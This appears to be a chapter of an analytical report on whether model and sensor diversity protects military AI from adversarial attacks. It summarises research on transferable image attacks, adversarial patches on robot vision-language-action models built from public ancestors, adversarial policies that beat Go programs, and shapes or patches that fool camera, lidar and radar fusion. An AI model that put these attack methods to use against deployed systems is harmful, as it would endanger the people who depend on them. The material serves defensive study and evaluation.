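Some published transfer rates may consist largely of mistakes the models would have made without an attack. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) tried seven attacks on images of skin, tissue, eyes and chests. They report transfer rates of 91% to 93% among three transformers and 72% to 82% among four convolutional networks. They did not test attacks from one family on the other, so the figures do not show whether mixing the two families would help.

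Curl and colleagues used networks trained to recognise everyday objects, did not retrain them on medical images, and counted every wrong answer as a success for the attack. Attacks normally succeed more often when larger alterations are allowed, but raising the limit from 2 to 32 steps out of 255 barely changed the success rate. It stayed between 75% and 79% for the convolutional networks and between 91% and 93% for the transformers. Curl and colleagues conclude that an attack's success has little to do with the size of the alteration. A simpler explanation is that the networks were misreading most of the images before they were altered.

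A limit on how much each pixel may change also assumes that the attacker can edit the digital image. An enemy in the field can usually change only the scene in front of the camera. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) comes a little closer to that situation. Its program used a language model to suggest plausible changes of background, weather, material or colour, and an image editor to make them. The program kept changing a photograph until the Swin transformer misclassified it or it had made 100 attempts.

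The edited pictures fooled Swin 89% of the time and ten other models 37% to 62% of the time, although the program had never consulted those ten. When Song and colleagues reused the written instructions on new photographs of the same kinds of object, Swin misread 37% of the pictures and the other models misread 32% to 58%. The instructions were evidently no more suited to Swin than to the rest, which suggests that they exploit weaknesses common to many models. These figures include ordinary mistakes, and an image editor can produce weather that no enemy can arrange. Even so, the results are more relevant to camouflage than results from changing individual pixels.

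### Robustly trained surrogates

Adversarial training protects a model against many attacks, but it also makes the model a better surrogate for preparing attacks on other models. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, trained 36 network designs this way and compared them with standard versions. For the transfer tests, they prepared attacks on four small designs and tried them on eight larger ones, using both versions of each. The table gives the share of 2,000 altered images that the target models still classified correctly, so a lower figure means a more successful attack.

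| Surrogate | Standard targets | Robustly trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Robustly trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Each column compares attacks on the same targets, so their ordinary mistakes cannot explain the difference between rows. Switching from a standard surrogate to a robustly trained one cut the accuracy of robustly trained targets from 48% to 13%. The pattern held within and between the convolutional and transformer families.

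Awad and colleagues propose that robust training leads different networks to rely on similar features. A network that can no longer use fragile details has to depend on features such as an object's shape, which other networks also use. An attack that fools it therefore has to disturb features that most models need. If several vendors follow the standard advice and train their models robustly, an enemy who also trains a model robustly will have an excellent surrogate for all of them. The 61% error rate in the 2026 benchmark may understate the errors such an enemy could cause, because the surrogate used there, ResNet-50, was not robustly trained.

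All the robustly trained models in the experiment came from one training recipe. Models from different recipes might have less in common.

### Training models to differ

Developers can try to train the shared weaknesses out of a group of models, called an ensemble. Early attempts trained the members to spread their confidence differently over the wrong answers, or to respond in different directions to small changes in the image. Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2020 that these ensembles were still easy to fool.

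Yang and colleagues' method, DVERGE, is based on a direct measure of shared vulnerability. Take a photograph of a dog and an unrelated photograph of a cat. Alter the cat slightly, within the budget, until an inner layer of model A responds to it almost as it does to the dog. A person still sees a cat, but A will probably answer "dog". Then show the altered cat to model B. If B also answers "dog", the two models share a weakness. Averaged over many pairs of photographs and many layers, the diversity of A and B is

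d(A, B) = ½ × (mean loss of B on images altered for A + mean loss of A on images altered for B),

where the loss is −ln(probability that the model gives to the false answer). If B gives "dog" a probability of 90%, the loss is 0.1, and if it gives "dog" 1%, the loss is 4.6. A high d therefore means that the models have different weaknesses.

DVERGE trains the models in turn, teaching each to recognise cats in images altered to fool the others. Adversarial training instead uses images altered to fool the model itself, which pushes it to stop using fragile features altogether. DVERGE lets a model keep fragile features as long as the other models do not depend on the same ones, which preserves more of its accuracy on normal images.

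Yang and colleagues trained three small networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. When attacks could change each colour value in an image by up to about 8 steps out of 255, only 3% to 6% of those that fooled one network also fooled another. With one earlier training method, 60% to 70% carried over, and with a second, more than 80% did between two of the three networks. Ensembles of five and eight networks resisted attacks built using outside networks better than ensembles of three.

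Yang and colleagues acknowledge that DVERGE spreads the weaknesses out without removing them. The ensemble still did poorly against attackers who could alter the image heavily or who had full access to all the models. If every drone carries the whole ensemble, an enemy can gain that access by capturing just one. Adding adversarial training helped but somewhat reduced accuracy on normal images.

Attacks have also improved since 2020. Yang and colleagues tested their ensembles against outside attackers using two methods that the 2026 benchmark also includes. In that benchmark, the two methods fooled the undefended models 19% to 76% of the time, while the strongest attack fooled them 91% to 99% of the time. None of the five defences in the benchmark was an ensemble trained for diversity, so it is unclear how much of DVERGE's advantage would remain against a modern attack.

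Another approach is to train the ensemble as a unit. In *Strength in Numbers*, an earlier DeepMind study that also used CIFAR-10, Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) found that ensembles with ordinary training had almost no resistance to a prolonged attack by someone with full access. Two networks trained together on images altered to fool the pair were more robust than one network of the same total size. The benefit depended on joint training, since combining two networks that had undergone adversarial training separately did not produce it.

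Both methods need every model in one place during training. A defence ministry that buys from competing vendors could not easily arrange this, and if it did, a thief who broke in could copy every model.

Simply mixing architectures is easier but may not improve accuracy. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch, 2023) combined 14 networks into all 364 possible groups of three. Differences in architecture produced more diversity than the other methods tried. On normal photographs, however, a majority vote made most groups less accurate than their best member, though averaging the networks' scores worked better. The study did not test deliberate attacks.

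### A vehicle missing from the data

Adding models cannot supply information missing from their shared training data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) proves a version of this for models that give yes-or-no answers. It counts a joint failure only when every model is wrong about the same input, so one correct model prevents it.

Suppose a rare type of vehicle makes up a share p of all vehicles, and a training set contains n vehicles picked at random. The probability that the set contains none of the rare type is (1 − p)ⁿ. If one vehicle in 1,000 is of this type and the set contains 1,000 vehicles, that probability is 37%. If the rare type is missing, nothing in the data distinguishes it from other vehicles, and every model trained on that set may make the same mistake, however many models there are.

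With t times as much data, the probability that all the models fail falls to about e⁻ᵗ. Reducing it to 1% takes 4.6 times as much data, and reducing it to 0.1% takes 6.9 times as much. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any training method, the multiple must in the worst case grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of 1/γ, where γ is the acceptable probability that all the models fail.

Some joint failures have a different cause, which extra models can fix. Training involves chance, such as the random numbers from which a network starts, and an unlucky start can produce an error that another start would avoid. Let q be the probability that a single training run gets a certain input wrong. Let ρ be an upper limit on how often the same random start would give different answers about it after training on two different datasets. If q is below one half, Cohen and colleagues show that k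 runs on one dataset all fail with a probability of at most

(2q + √ρ)ᵏ,

for at least a share 1 − √ρ of the datasets that might have arisen. If q is 5% and ρ is 1%, the limit for three models is 0.2³, or 0.8%, and it holds for at least 90% of datasets. Training methods with such a low ρ need a great deal of data, though, so Cohen and colleagues usually prefer to give each model data of its own.

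If a developer has only one dataset, splitting it can also help. In a simplified setting, Cohen and colleagues show that two models trained on separate halves have a better guarantee against joint failure than two copies of one model trained on everything. The benefit depends on how the models' answers are combined. Suppose that a dataset would contain three examples of a rare vehicle on average, and that a model recognises the vehicle if it has seen at least one. A single model trained on all the data then has a 5% chance of missing it. If three models each receive a third of the data, the chance that all three miss it is also 5%, but the chance that at least two do is 31%, so splitting the data would make this failure six times as likely under a majority vote.

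These calculations concern inputs that arrive by chance. But an enemy can make a new vehicle or new camouflage after the defender has collected the data, so no model's training set will include it.

### A robot's ancestors

Models built from the same ancestor model can share a weakness even if different developers finish them. Many robots now use vision-language-action models, which take a camera image and a written instruction and choose the robot's next movement. Developers usually make them by retraining a vision-language model, which answers questions about images and is often public. In *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026) investigated whether an attacker with access only to this public ancestor could disrupt a robot.

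Their main target was OpenVLA, a robot model descended from the vision-language model Prismatic-7B. They placed prepared square patches at random positions in the camera view of a simulated robot arm, each covering 5% of the view. OpenVLA completed 69% of its tasks without a patch, 49% with a patch of random noise and 48% with a plain grey one, so blocking part of the view was enough to do considerable damage. A prepared patch therefore counts as a successful transfer only if it lowers the completion rate further than random noise does.

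Pang and colleagues prepared three kinds of patch on each of three surrogates. The last column of the table shows how much more the patch combining their two methods reduced success than random noise did.

| Surrogate | Relation to OpenVLA | Tasks completed | Extra fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random noise) | | 49% | |
| Prismatic-7B | Direct ancestor | 33–41% | 16 points |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Same language component, different visual one | 44–45% | 5 points |
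| PaliGemma-3B | Different language component, partly similar visual one | 49–50% | 0 points |

About a third of the extra effect remained with a partial relative in place of the direct ancestor, and none remained with the distant model. The attacker did not need to know the robot's tasks, because patches prepared with pictures from another robot dataset worked just as well.

Patches made using Prismatic-7B also worked on UniVLA, a robot model that another team had built from it. UniVLA completed 93% of its tasks without a patch, 68% with random noise and 46% with the combined patch. A buyer who chose OpenVLA and UniVLA for diversity would have had models from different developers with the same weakness.

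Patches prepared on one model do not always work well against robot models descended from it. A third robot model, π0.5, completed 97% of its tasks without a patch, 95% with random noise and 92% to 94% with patches prepared on its direct ancestor, PaliGemma-3B. Pang and colleagues give two possible reasons. π0.5's developers changed a large part of the ancestor during retraining, and π0.5 refines each movement in several steps, which may smooth out the disturbance. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. OpenVLA, an unrelated robot model, was a better surrogate for π0.5 than PaliGemma-3B was. An older type of patch prepared on OpenVLA reduced success to between 83% and 88%.

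Pang and colleagues did not test groups of models, so their results only suggest that the models' ancestry matters more than their number. Suppose a force fields five types of robot, whose image-recognition models different companies have lightly retrained from the same public model. One adversarial patch designed against that public model may disrupt all five, and a sixth model from the same source would add little protection. Two models with unrelated ancestors might force the enemy to prepare two patches and get both into the robots' view. Common ancestry mattered similarly for operating systems.

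In the 2026 image benchmark, one attack defeated seven networks, none of them derived from another. But all seven sorted photographs into the same standard set of categories and were presumably trained on much the same pictures. Training data is part of a model's lineage too, so the networks may have been more closely related than their architectures suggested.

A more serious doubt is whether the robot attack was strong enough. In the benchmark, the basic attack also seemed not to transfer between convolutional networks and transformers, but a better one did. Someone may yet find a patch that transfers from PaliGemma-3B to OpenVLA. The three surrogates differed in architecture as well as ancestry, and all the attacks on robots were run in simulation. They targeted only cameras, and deceiving several kinds of sensor at once is a separate problem.

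Pang and colleagues point out that an attacker has to know which ancestor a model descends from, so a developer who keeps this secret gains some protection. A defender who knows the ancestry can prepare one set of adversarial patches on each public ancestor and try them on every model that descends from it. A buyer comparing two vendors could use this test to check, with little effort, whether their products share an inherited weakness.

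## Go programs that share a weakness

An image classifier can only give a wrong label, but a program that chooses actions, such as where to send a drone or when to fire, can also fall into a trap, which an enemy can set without altering any image. The best evidence on whether separately built programs fall into the same traps comes from Go, a board game that several organisations have trained programs to play better than any human.

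In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures it by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, the strongest program with public code when the research began, learned mostly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then examines how play could continue. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

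### A ring of stones

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that KataGo misjudges groups that form a ring. The attacker places a small group that looks lost and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's stones join up into a ring, which the attacker slowly encircles from outside. For a long time KataGo could save the ring, for instance by capturing the stones inside it, but it plays elsewhere, and the attacker captures the whole ring and wins. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture, so an operator watching it would get almost no warning.

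The attacking program learned the ring attack in training, without being given any information about rings. Wang and colleagues trained it against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions. It could query KataGo's network about any position but had no access to the network's parameters. It first learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues added a rule to prevent this and repeated the training, and after about a million games the program had learned the ring attack. The training used 14% as much computing as KataGo's own.

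The attacker won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits per move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer. But the attacker plays like a beginner and loses to human amateurs.

### Programs from other organisations

Wang and colleagues then ran the same attacker, without retraining, against two superhuman programs from other teams. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). With so few wins, the true rates could be as low as 1% or as high as 12%. Deeper search does not explain the drop from 97%, because both programs searched far less than KataGo did when it lost 82% of games at a million visits. Someone who had switched from KataGo to either program would have avoided most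 of these losses. Even so, a beginner should not win any games against programs that almost always beat the best humans. The attacker was also at a disadvantage because it still predicted its opponent's replies as if it were playing KataGo.

Human players had much more success with the same idea. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the attacker's games and then played without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on a public Go server, and won again after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a very large advantage. That program was a version of KataGo, so those wins don't show whether other organisations' programs share the weakness. But Pelrine also beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, and *Human games*, the team's collection of records, lists six wins in nine games against it at 4,096 visits. Other people have since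 used ring attacks to beat ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt, a program from the Chinese company Tencent.

Six wins in nine games is a small sample, and Leela Zero was searching less deeply than when it faced the automated attacker. Still, the gap between 6% and 67% suggests that the automated test mostly measured how well one attacker's habits worked against a new opponent. Leela Zero already had the weakness, and a person who understood it could adapt the attack. Weak attacks on image models gave similarly false reassurance. A buyer who had tested Leela Zero only with the automated attack might have called it a good partner for KataGo. According to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*, Pelrine described the method as "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn.

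### Three defences

In December 2022 KataGo's developers changed its training so that a small share of games, at first 0.08%, started from positions with a ring attack under way. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two of their own.

KataGo's new training stopped the original attack completely. Tseng and colleagues then retrained the attacker, and it won 65% of games at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 version. The developers added positions from this attack to KataGo's training too, which cut its win rate to 3%. Another round of retraining produced an attacker that built a larger ring and won 75% of games against the May 2024 version. That round used less than 1% as much computing as KataGo's own training, or 9% counting the earlier attackers it started from.

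The retraining also turned up an exploit unrelated to rings. KataGo gives away two stones in a spot where it needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. This "gift" attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, but its success fell sharply above about 1,000 visits. It won no games against the 2022 version. However, KataGo's developer found that older networks misjudged the same positions, so programs can share a weakness even when an attack that beats one never beats the other. The attacker presumably could not steer the older networks into those positions.

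For their second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The final defender beat all eight attackers it had trained against, but a ninth won 59% of games at 4,096 visits. They also trained a separate attacker that had never met the intermediate defenders, using 5% as much computing as the defender had taken. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence gave some protection. The defence also weakened ordinary play, and the defended program lost 66% of ordinary games to the undefended one. Training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders.

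The ninth attacker won 36% of games at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 KataGo, which it had never played and which a different team had defended by a different method. The attacker trained against that KataGo won only 5% against the nine-round program. An enemy would try attacks in both directions, so the 5% alone would overstate how well the two programs work as a pair.

The third defence was a different architecture. KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all use convolutional networks, which work from small neighbourhoods of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local method of judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a transformer, using only games it had played against itself. It reached the level of top human players and won two of three games against professionals.

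The original attack won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. After retraining, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The retrained attacker also did well against a small convolutional program that Tseng and colleagues had trained in the same way for comparison, so the weakness it exploited was not unique to transformers. Pelrine beat the transformer too, and found it the easiest of the defended programs to attack.

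| Defended program | Wins for a known attack | Wins for a newly trained attacker at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 0% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3% | 56% |
| Program after nine rounds of training | under 5% | 42% |
| Transformer | 2.5% | 78% |

Tested only against known attacks, all four programs would have looked nearly safe. The transformer had far less training than the others, and its attacker used more computing than it did, so the 78% result does not show that it is the weakest design.

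### Network, training or a hard idea

The transformer test rules out convolutional networks as the whole explanation. This matters for KataGo because its release notes, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), announce experimental support for training transformers. Architecture may still affect how bad the weakness is. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, mixed convolutional and transformer layers and tested the network on 24 games from the original attack. The attack's estimated chance of success fell from 70% to 24%. But this was a known attack, and Tseng and colleagues' transformer also resisted a known attack until someone trained a new attack against it.

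Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause. A program that plays only copies of itself gains little from exploring strange strategies, and it may settle on a way of judging groups that works against those copies but not against other opponents. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) gives this some support from other games. In self-play, the network learns from the results of its own flawed play, so an early mistake can distort everything it learns later.

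Ju and colleagues' experiment fits poorly with this explanation, though they did not design it to test self-play. To save computing, they trained their full-board networks on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play, and the purely convolutional one was still at 70%. So the weakness probably does not require self-play. Self-play could still be one route to it, because large rings are rare in normal Go, and a network may see too few of them whether it learns from self-play or from human games.

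A shortage of examples can't fully explain the weakness either. The defended programs trained on many rings and still lost to slightly different ones, whereas a person who can beat one version of the attack can beat nearly all of them. The networks seem to learn particular rings and miss the general idea. The transformer misjudged a ring even on an 11-by-11 board, giving White an 80% chance of winning in a position that Black was winning. When Tseng and colleagues swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate dropped to a correct 2%. In the difficulty model, the ring is an input with a high θ for every program anyone has tried.

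These experiments cannot show whether the weakness comes from self-play or from a more general difficulty that neural networks have with the idea. Testing this would require a strong program trained in another way, perhaps against a varied population of opponents, and a new attacker trained against it. Results from much smaller games suggest that neural networks are not the only problem. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) attacked self-play agents by removing some of their available moves. The agents were brittle across five learning algorithms, one of which uses a table instead of a neural network, and the attack carried over from one agent to another. However, removing a player's moves is closer to jamming than to setting a trap.

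Whichever explanation is right, two Go programs that both learned by self-play make a poor pair, even if rival organisations built them. A better partner would judge groups differently. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) cites the attacks on KataGo and discusses programs that prove whether a group can survive, whereas KataGo relies on a learned estimate. Such a solver should not share the networks' misjudgement, but it works on one local fight at a time, and a ring of stones can stretch across much of the board.

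A human amateur would also be a good partner for this one task, since Tseng and colleagues estimate that an amateur can find the right defence virtually every time. But KataGo plays far better than any amateur, so the amateur would be wrong in almost every other disagreement, and a rule that let the amateur overrule KataGo freely would lose more games than it saved. The rule would have to cover only the safety of large groups, and nobody could write it without already knowing about the weakness.

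### A million practice games

Go differs from war in ways that help the attacker. Both players see the whole board, so the attacker knows what the victim knows and can steer it towards a trap for a hundred moves. A commander with partial and noisy information could rarely do that, though the same uncertainty might hide a trap from the defender. Go also favours the defender in some ways, because the attacker can only make legal moves and the programs are much further above human level than most AI is at messier tasks. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may nevertheless be unusually vulnerable.

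The automated attacker also needed a million games against an opponent that never changed, and unlimited access to its network. An enemy could arrange this with a model copied from a captured drone and a good simulator, but not with a system it had only met in battle. Pelrine's wins show that an attacker can get around this problem by learning the trick from a public program and then using it on a private one, though this also took practice. One of the later ring attacks worked only after more than 20 attempts against KataGo at 512 visits, while another worked on the third attempt at 4,096 visits. Pelrine could carry out the gift attack by hand only when KataGo did no search. An enemy could perhaps accept 20 failed attempts if each lost only a cheap decoy, but a bomber crew could not risk that many.

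## Different sensors: cameras, lidar, radar and missile seekers

Image models share weaknesses partly because they all work from the same picture. A second kind of sensor gives the system different evidence. A camera records the light an object reflects. Lidar fires laser pulses and times their return to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar times the return of radio waves, which reflect strongly from metal and travel through most rain and fog.

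The same paint pattern can fool two image models but has little effect on a radar echo. To hide a tank from both a camera and a radar, the enemy must change how the tank looks and how it reflects radio waves, without either change undermining the other. A radar-absorbing cover, for example, is not much use if its shape stands out in a photograph. There is therefore a stronger case for adding a second type of sensor than a second image model, provided the enemy cannot find one physical change that affects both sensors and the system combines them sensibly.

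### Either sensor or both

Suppose camouflage hides a tank from the camera 60% of the time and from the radar 10% of the time, independently. If the system accepts a detection from either sensor, the tank escapes only when both miss it, which happens 0.6 × 0.1 = 6% of the time. If the system requires a detection from both sensors, the tank escapes when either misses it, which happens 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 64% of the time.

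Now suppose the enemy wants the system to fire at a decoy that fools the camera 60% of the time and the radar 10% of the time. The order reverses, as it does with any voting rule.

| The system acts on | Real target hidden | False target accepted |
|---|---|---|
| the camera alone | 60% | 60% |
| the radar alone | 10% | 10% |
| either sensor | 6% | 64% |
| both sensors together | 64% | 6% |

Suppose a radar misses 10% of tanks, an easily fooled camera misses 60%, and their misses are independent. If the weapon needs only one sensor to detect a tank, adding the camera to the radar cuts the chance of missing it from 10% to 6%. If both sensors must detect the tank, adding the camera raises that chance to 64%. A buyer who knows only that a weapon has two sensors can't tell which rule it uses.

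The sensors may not fail independently. If the camouflage fools both with probability j, a system that accepts a detection from either sensor misses the tank with probability j, and a system that needs both misses it with probability 0.6 + 0.1 − j. With independent failures, j is 6%. If whatever fools the radar always fools the camera, j rises to 10%, and the system that accepts either sensor does no better than radar alone. An enemy who designs the camouflage with both sensors in mind may also raise the camera's 60% and the radar's 10%, which would do more harm than the correlation.

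A force could have a drone turn for a closer look when either sensor reports a target, but fire only when both do. This limits attacks on decoys without ignoring the tank, but it takes time, and the closer look has to provide new evidence. If the camouflage works equally well from every angle, the drone will keep circling the tank without attacking it.

### One shape that fools camera and lidar

Before 2021, researchers usually attacked the sensors of self-driving cars one at a time, and many recommended adding a second kind of sensor as the defence. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, looked for a single physical change that would defeat both cameras and lidar. Stickers alter an object's colours but not its shape, so they barely affect lidar. Shape affects both sensors because it determines where the laser pulses bounce and how the object looks in a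 picture.

The researchers began with digital models of a traffic cone, a bench and a toy car large enough for a child to sit in. A program then moved points on each object's surface, by about 3.4 cm on average, until neither the camera model nor the lidar model recognised the object. The method worked against four pairs of models, each combining one of two lidar models with one of two camera models, all from the driving systems Baidu Apollo and Autoware. The researchers tested each object in 100 recorded road scenes where the unaltered version was always detected.

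An attack counted as a success only if both models missed the object, so no rule for combining their answers could have detected it. The altered cones and benches succeeded in every scene, and the toy cars in 91% to 97% of scenes. Random dents of a similar size in the cone succeeded only 8% of the time, so ordinary wear and damage would rarely have this effect.

The shapes also worked in physical tests, though on a small scale. A lidar mounted on a real vehicle detected an ordinary 75 cm box in 84 of 99 frames and a 3D-printed altered cube in one of 108. Cao and colleagues then lost access to the vehicle, so they tested both sensors together on a model road, using a phone camera, a real lidar and a cone less than a sixth of normal size. Both sensors missed the altered cone at 18 of 20 positions. In a driving simulator, a car controlled by Apollo hit the full-size altered cone in all 100 runs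 and never hit a normal one.

These results disprove the assumption that nobody can fool two kinds of sensor at once, but the attacker had full knowledge of both models. When Cao and colleagues tried the toy cars on pairs of models that the cars had not been shaped to fool, about 75% of the attacks succeeded. Changing the models while keeping the same sensors would therefore have stopped only about a quarter of the attacks. None of the attacks targeted radar, and a tank is much harder to reshape than a cone.

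Radar can also be attacked, however. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars' sensors and describe one from 2024, by Zhu and colleagues, in which reflective objects, which can be made of metal foil, interfered with camera, lidar and radar at the same time. Only seven of the 48 studies attacked systems that combine sensors. Researchers who break a single sensor often propose combining several as a defence, but Khan and colleagues found that these researchers frequently offer no evidence that this would stop their attack.

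Drones often pair a normal camera with an infrared one, which sees heat. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *CDUPatch*, a study led from the Chinese Academy of Military Science, designed a printed foam panel, 1.2 metres square, that lies on a vehicle's roof and misleads both cameras. Its colours absorb different amounts of sunlight, so a printed pattern also becomes a pattern of warm and cool patches. In a simplified model, the surface temperature in kelvins is

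T = (αG/(εσ) + T_air⁴)^¼,

where α is the share of sunlight that the colour absorbs, G is the strength of the sunlight, ε describes how readily the material radiates heat, and σ is a physical constant. Black paint has an α of about 0.9 and white paint about 0.2. In sunlight of 500 watts per square metre, with the air at 20°C and ε at 0.9, black would reach about 84°C and white about 38°C. Real panels would be cooler because the formula leaves out the wind.

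Long and colleagues photographed printed colours with both cameras and trained a small network to predict how warm each colour would look. A program could then search for one pattern that lowered a detector's confidence on both cameras' images. They report that the panels worked in outdoor tests at various distances and angles.

The trick fails at night, when G in the formula is zero and every colour settles at the temperature of the air, so the heat pattern disappears. The normal camera sees little in the dark, so the drone would then depend on its infrared camera, which this panel could not fool. Visible and infrared cameras are different modalities, but paint in sunlight affects both. Paint does not affect radar in this way, so radar should make a better partner for either camera.

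### Fooling one sensor out of two

Many modern systems merge the measurements from different sensors, often inside a single neural network that produces one answer, rather than drawing a separate conclusion from each sensor. This approach, called fusion, usually improves accuracy, but it leaves no voting rule for a buyer to inspect. The network learns from its training data how much weight to give each sensor, and it may learn to give one too much.

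In that case the enemy does not need a trick that works on both. Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, attacked six networks that combine cameras with lidar, using printed patches that affected only the camera. With a patch on the target, the networks' average confidence that the object was there fell from 0.73 to 0.16, a drop of 79%. The confidence of a network with cameras alone fell by 90%. The lidar correctly measured a solid object in every case, but its measurements had little effect on the networks' output.

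A patch on the road, away from any vehicle or pedestrian, disrupted two of the six networks. One network's detection score, which rises with correct detections and falls with false alarms, dropped from 0.82 to 0.35. The other four were unaffected, apparently because they rely mainly on the parts of the image that contain objects. Networks with identical sensors can thus differ considerably in how an enemy can attack them. A force that used several would make this kind of patch less useful, though all six were vulnerable to a patch on the target.

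Lidar can also be the weak point. *Safety in Embodied AI*, a 2026 survey, describes a 2022 attack by Hallyburton and colleagues that used false laser signals to defeat eight widely used systems, some with lidar alone and some with cameras as well. The survey calls it the frustum attack, after the wedge of space that a camera sees behind any patch of its image. The two sensors can check each other only on what both can measure, and a camera measures direction well but distance badly. If an attacker adds false lidar points in the same direction as a real car but at another distance, the points are still consistent with the camera image.

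False data can do more damage than missing data. In *MSC-Bench*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) simulated sensor faults in six camera–lidar networks, including three designs that Cheng and colleagues had attacked. Losing the pictures from several cameras or many of the lidar's returns had little effect. In Cheng and colleagues' earlier study, a patch cut the same three designs' confidence in a target by 69% to 89%. The two studies measure different things, but the contrast makes sense because a network can fall back on lidar when a picture is missing, whereas an altered picture gives it false evidence.

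Camera and lidar faults that were almost harmless separately made the networks perform much worse when Liu and colleagues combined them. A tester who disables one sensor at a time could conclude that neither is essential and miss the danger of losing both. The network that was most accurate on undamaged data was not the one that withstood the faults best.

### Cameras that overrule radar

The most recent comparison of attacks on different sensors is *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, October 2026). It tests five networks on recorded drives, two that detect objects and three that estimate distances, and degrades one sensor at a time. The camera attacks simulate blur, vibration and an extra lens in front of the camera. The radar attacks falsify distances, add ghost echoes or delete up to 70% of the real ones. The table gives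 the worst result for four of the networks.

| Network and task | Worst camera attack | Worst radar attack |
|---|---|---|
| CRN, finding objects | score falls 25% | score falls 8% |
| RADIANT, finding objects | score falls 26% | score falls 4% |
| Cam&mmWave, judging distance | error grows 5.3 times | error grows 1.1 times |
| DORN, judging distance | error grows 4.5 times | error grows 1.2 times |

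The two columns come from tests with somewhat different scores on clean data, so small differences between the columns mean little, but the overall imbalance is too large to explain this way.

Zhou and colleagues explain that the object-finding networks generally use the camera to suggest where objects might be and then keep only the radar echoes that match a suggestion. False echoes do little harm because the network discards most of them, but this does not make the radar the robust half of the system. The network may also discard a true echo from a vehicle that the camera has missed. In the terms of the earlier example, the camera has a veto, so an enemy can evade the whole system by hiding from the camera.

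The camera results may understate this dependence, because the attacks altered only the pictures from the front camera, one of six on the car. Several quite different attacks lowered CRN's score to almost the same level, about 0.35, and stronger versions barely lowered it further. That would happen if the network had by then lost nearly everything it could find in the front view and the radar had recovered very little. The study does not break the scores down by direction, so this is a guess.

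A buyer could test for such dependence by hiding an object from each sensor in turn and checking whether the other one still finds it. If deleting most of the radar's echoes barely changes the system's performance, the radar adds little protection. Zhou and colleagues did not attack both sensors at once. They also did not search for the most damaging radar signal, so a skilled enemy could probably do better than their 8%.

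### A phantom pedestrian

All these attacks try to hide something, apart from some of the false radar and lidar signals. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) tried to create a false target by making the camera and lidar agree. They added a picture of a car or pedestrian to the camera image and a matching cluster of points to the lidar data, at the same place 20 to 40 metres ahead. The system reported the phantom in 342 of 400 scenes (85.5%), slightly more often for cars than for pedestrians.

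If the attack had succeeded against each sensor independently and at the same rate, that rate would have been about 92%, since 0.92 × 0.92 is roughly 0.85. That would be a serious problem for a rule that requires the sensors to agree, but the experiment does not quite establish it, because Khan and Hasan never tested the false picture or the false points alone. The detector they used, PointPillars, was originally lidar-only, so the false points might have been enough by themselves.

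They also edited recorded data rather than building the equipment. A real attacker would need to project an image and inject laser signals so that both arrived within about a tenth of a second and lined up from the viewpoint of a moving car. This would be very hard against a drone approaching from an unknown direction. An inflatable tank with a metal coating and a heater is a much simpler way to make sensors agree, because all the signals come from one object in one place.

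### Who decides when two sensors disagree

When a system has three sensors, two can outvote the third even when the third is right, as two frozen vanes did on the Lufthansa A321. A system with only two sensors, of different kinds, has no majority when they disagree. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, describe this problem on an experimental self-driving golf cart that measured distance with both lidar and a pair of cameras. The cart relied on the lidar and used the cameras as a check. Unless they added a third channel, the designers had to favour one of the two, which weakens the benefit of having both.

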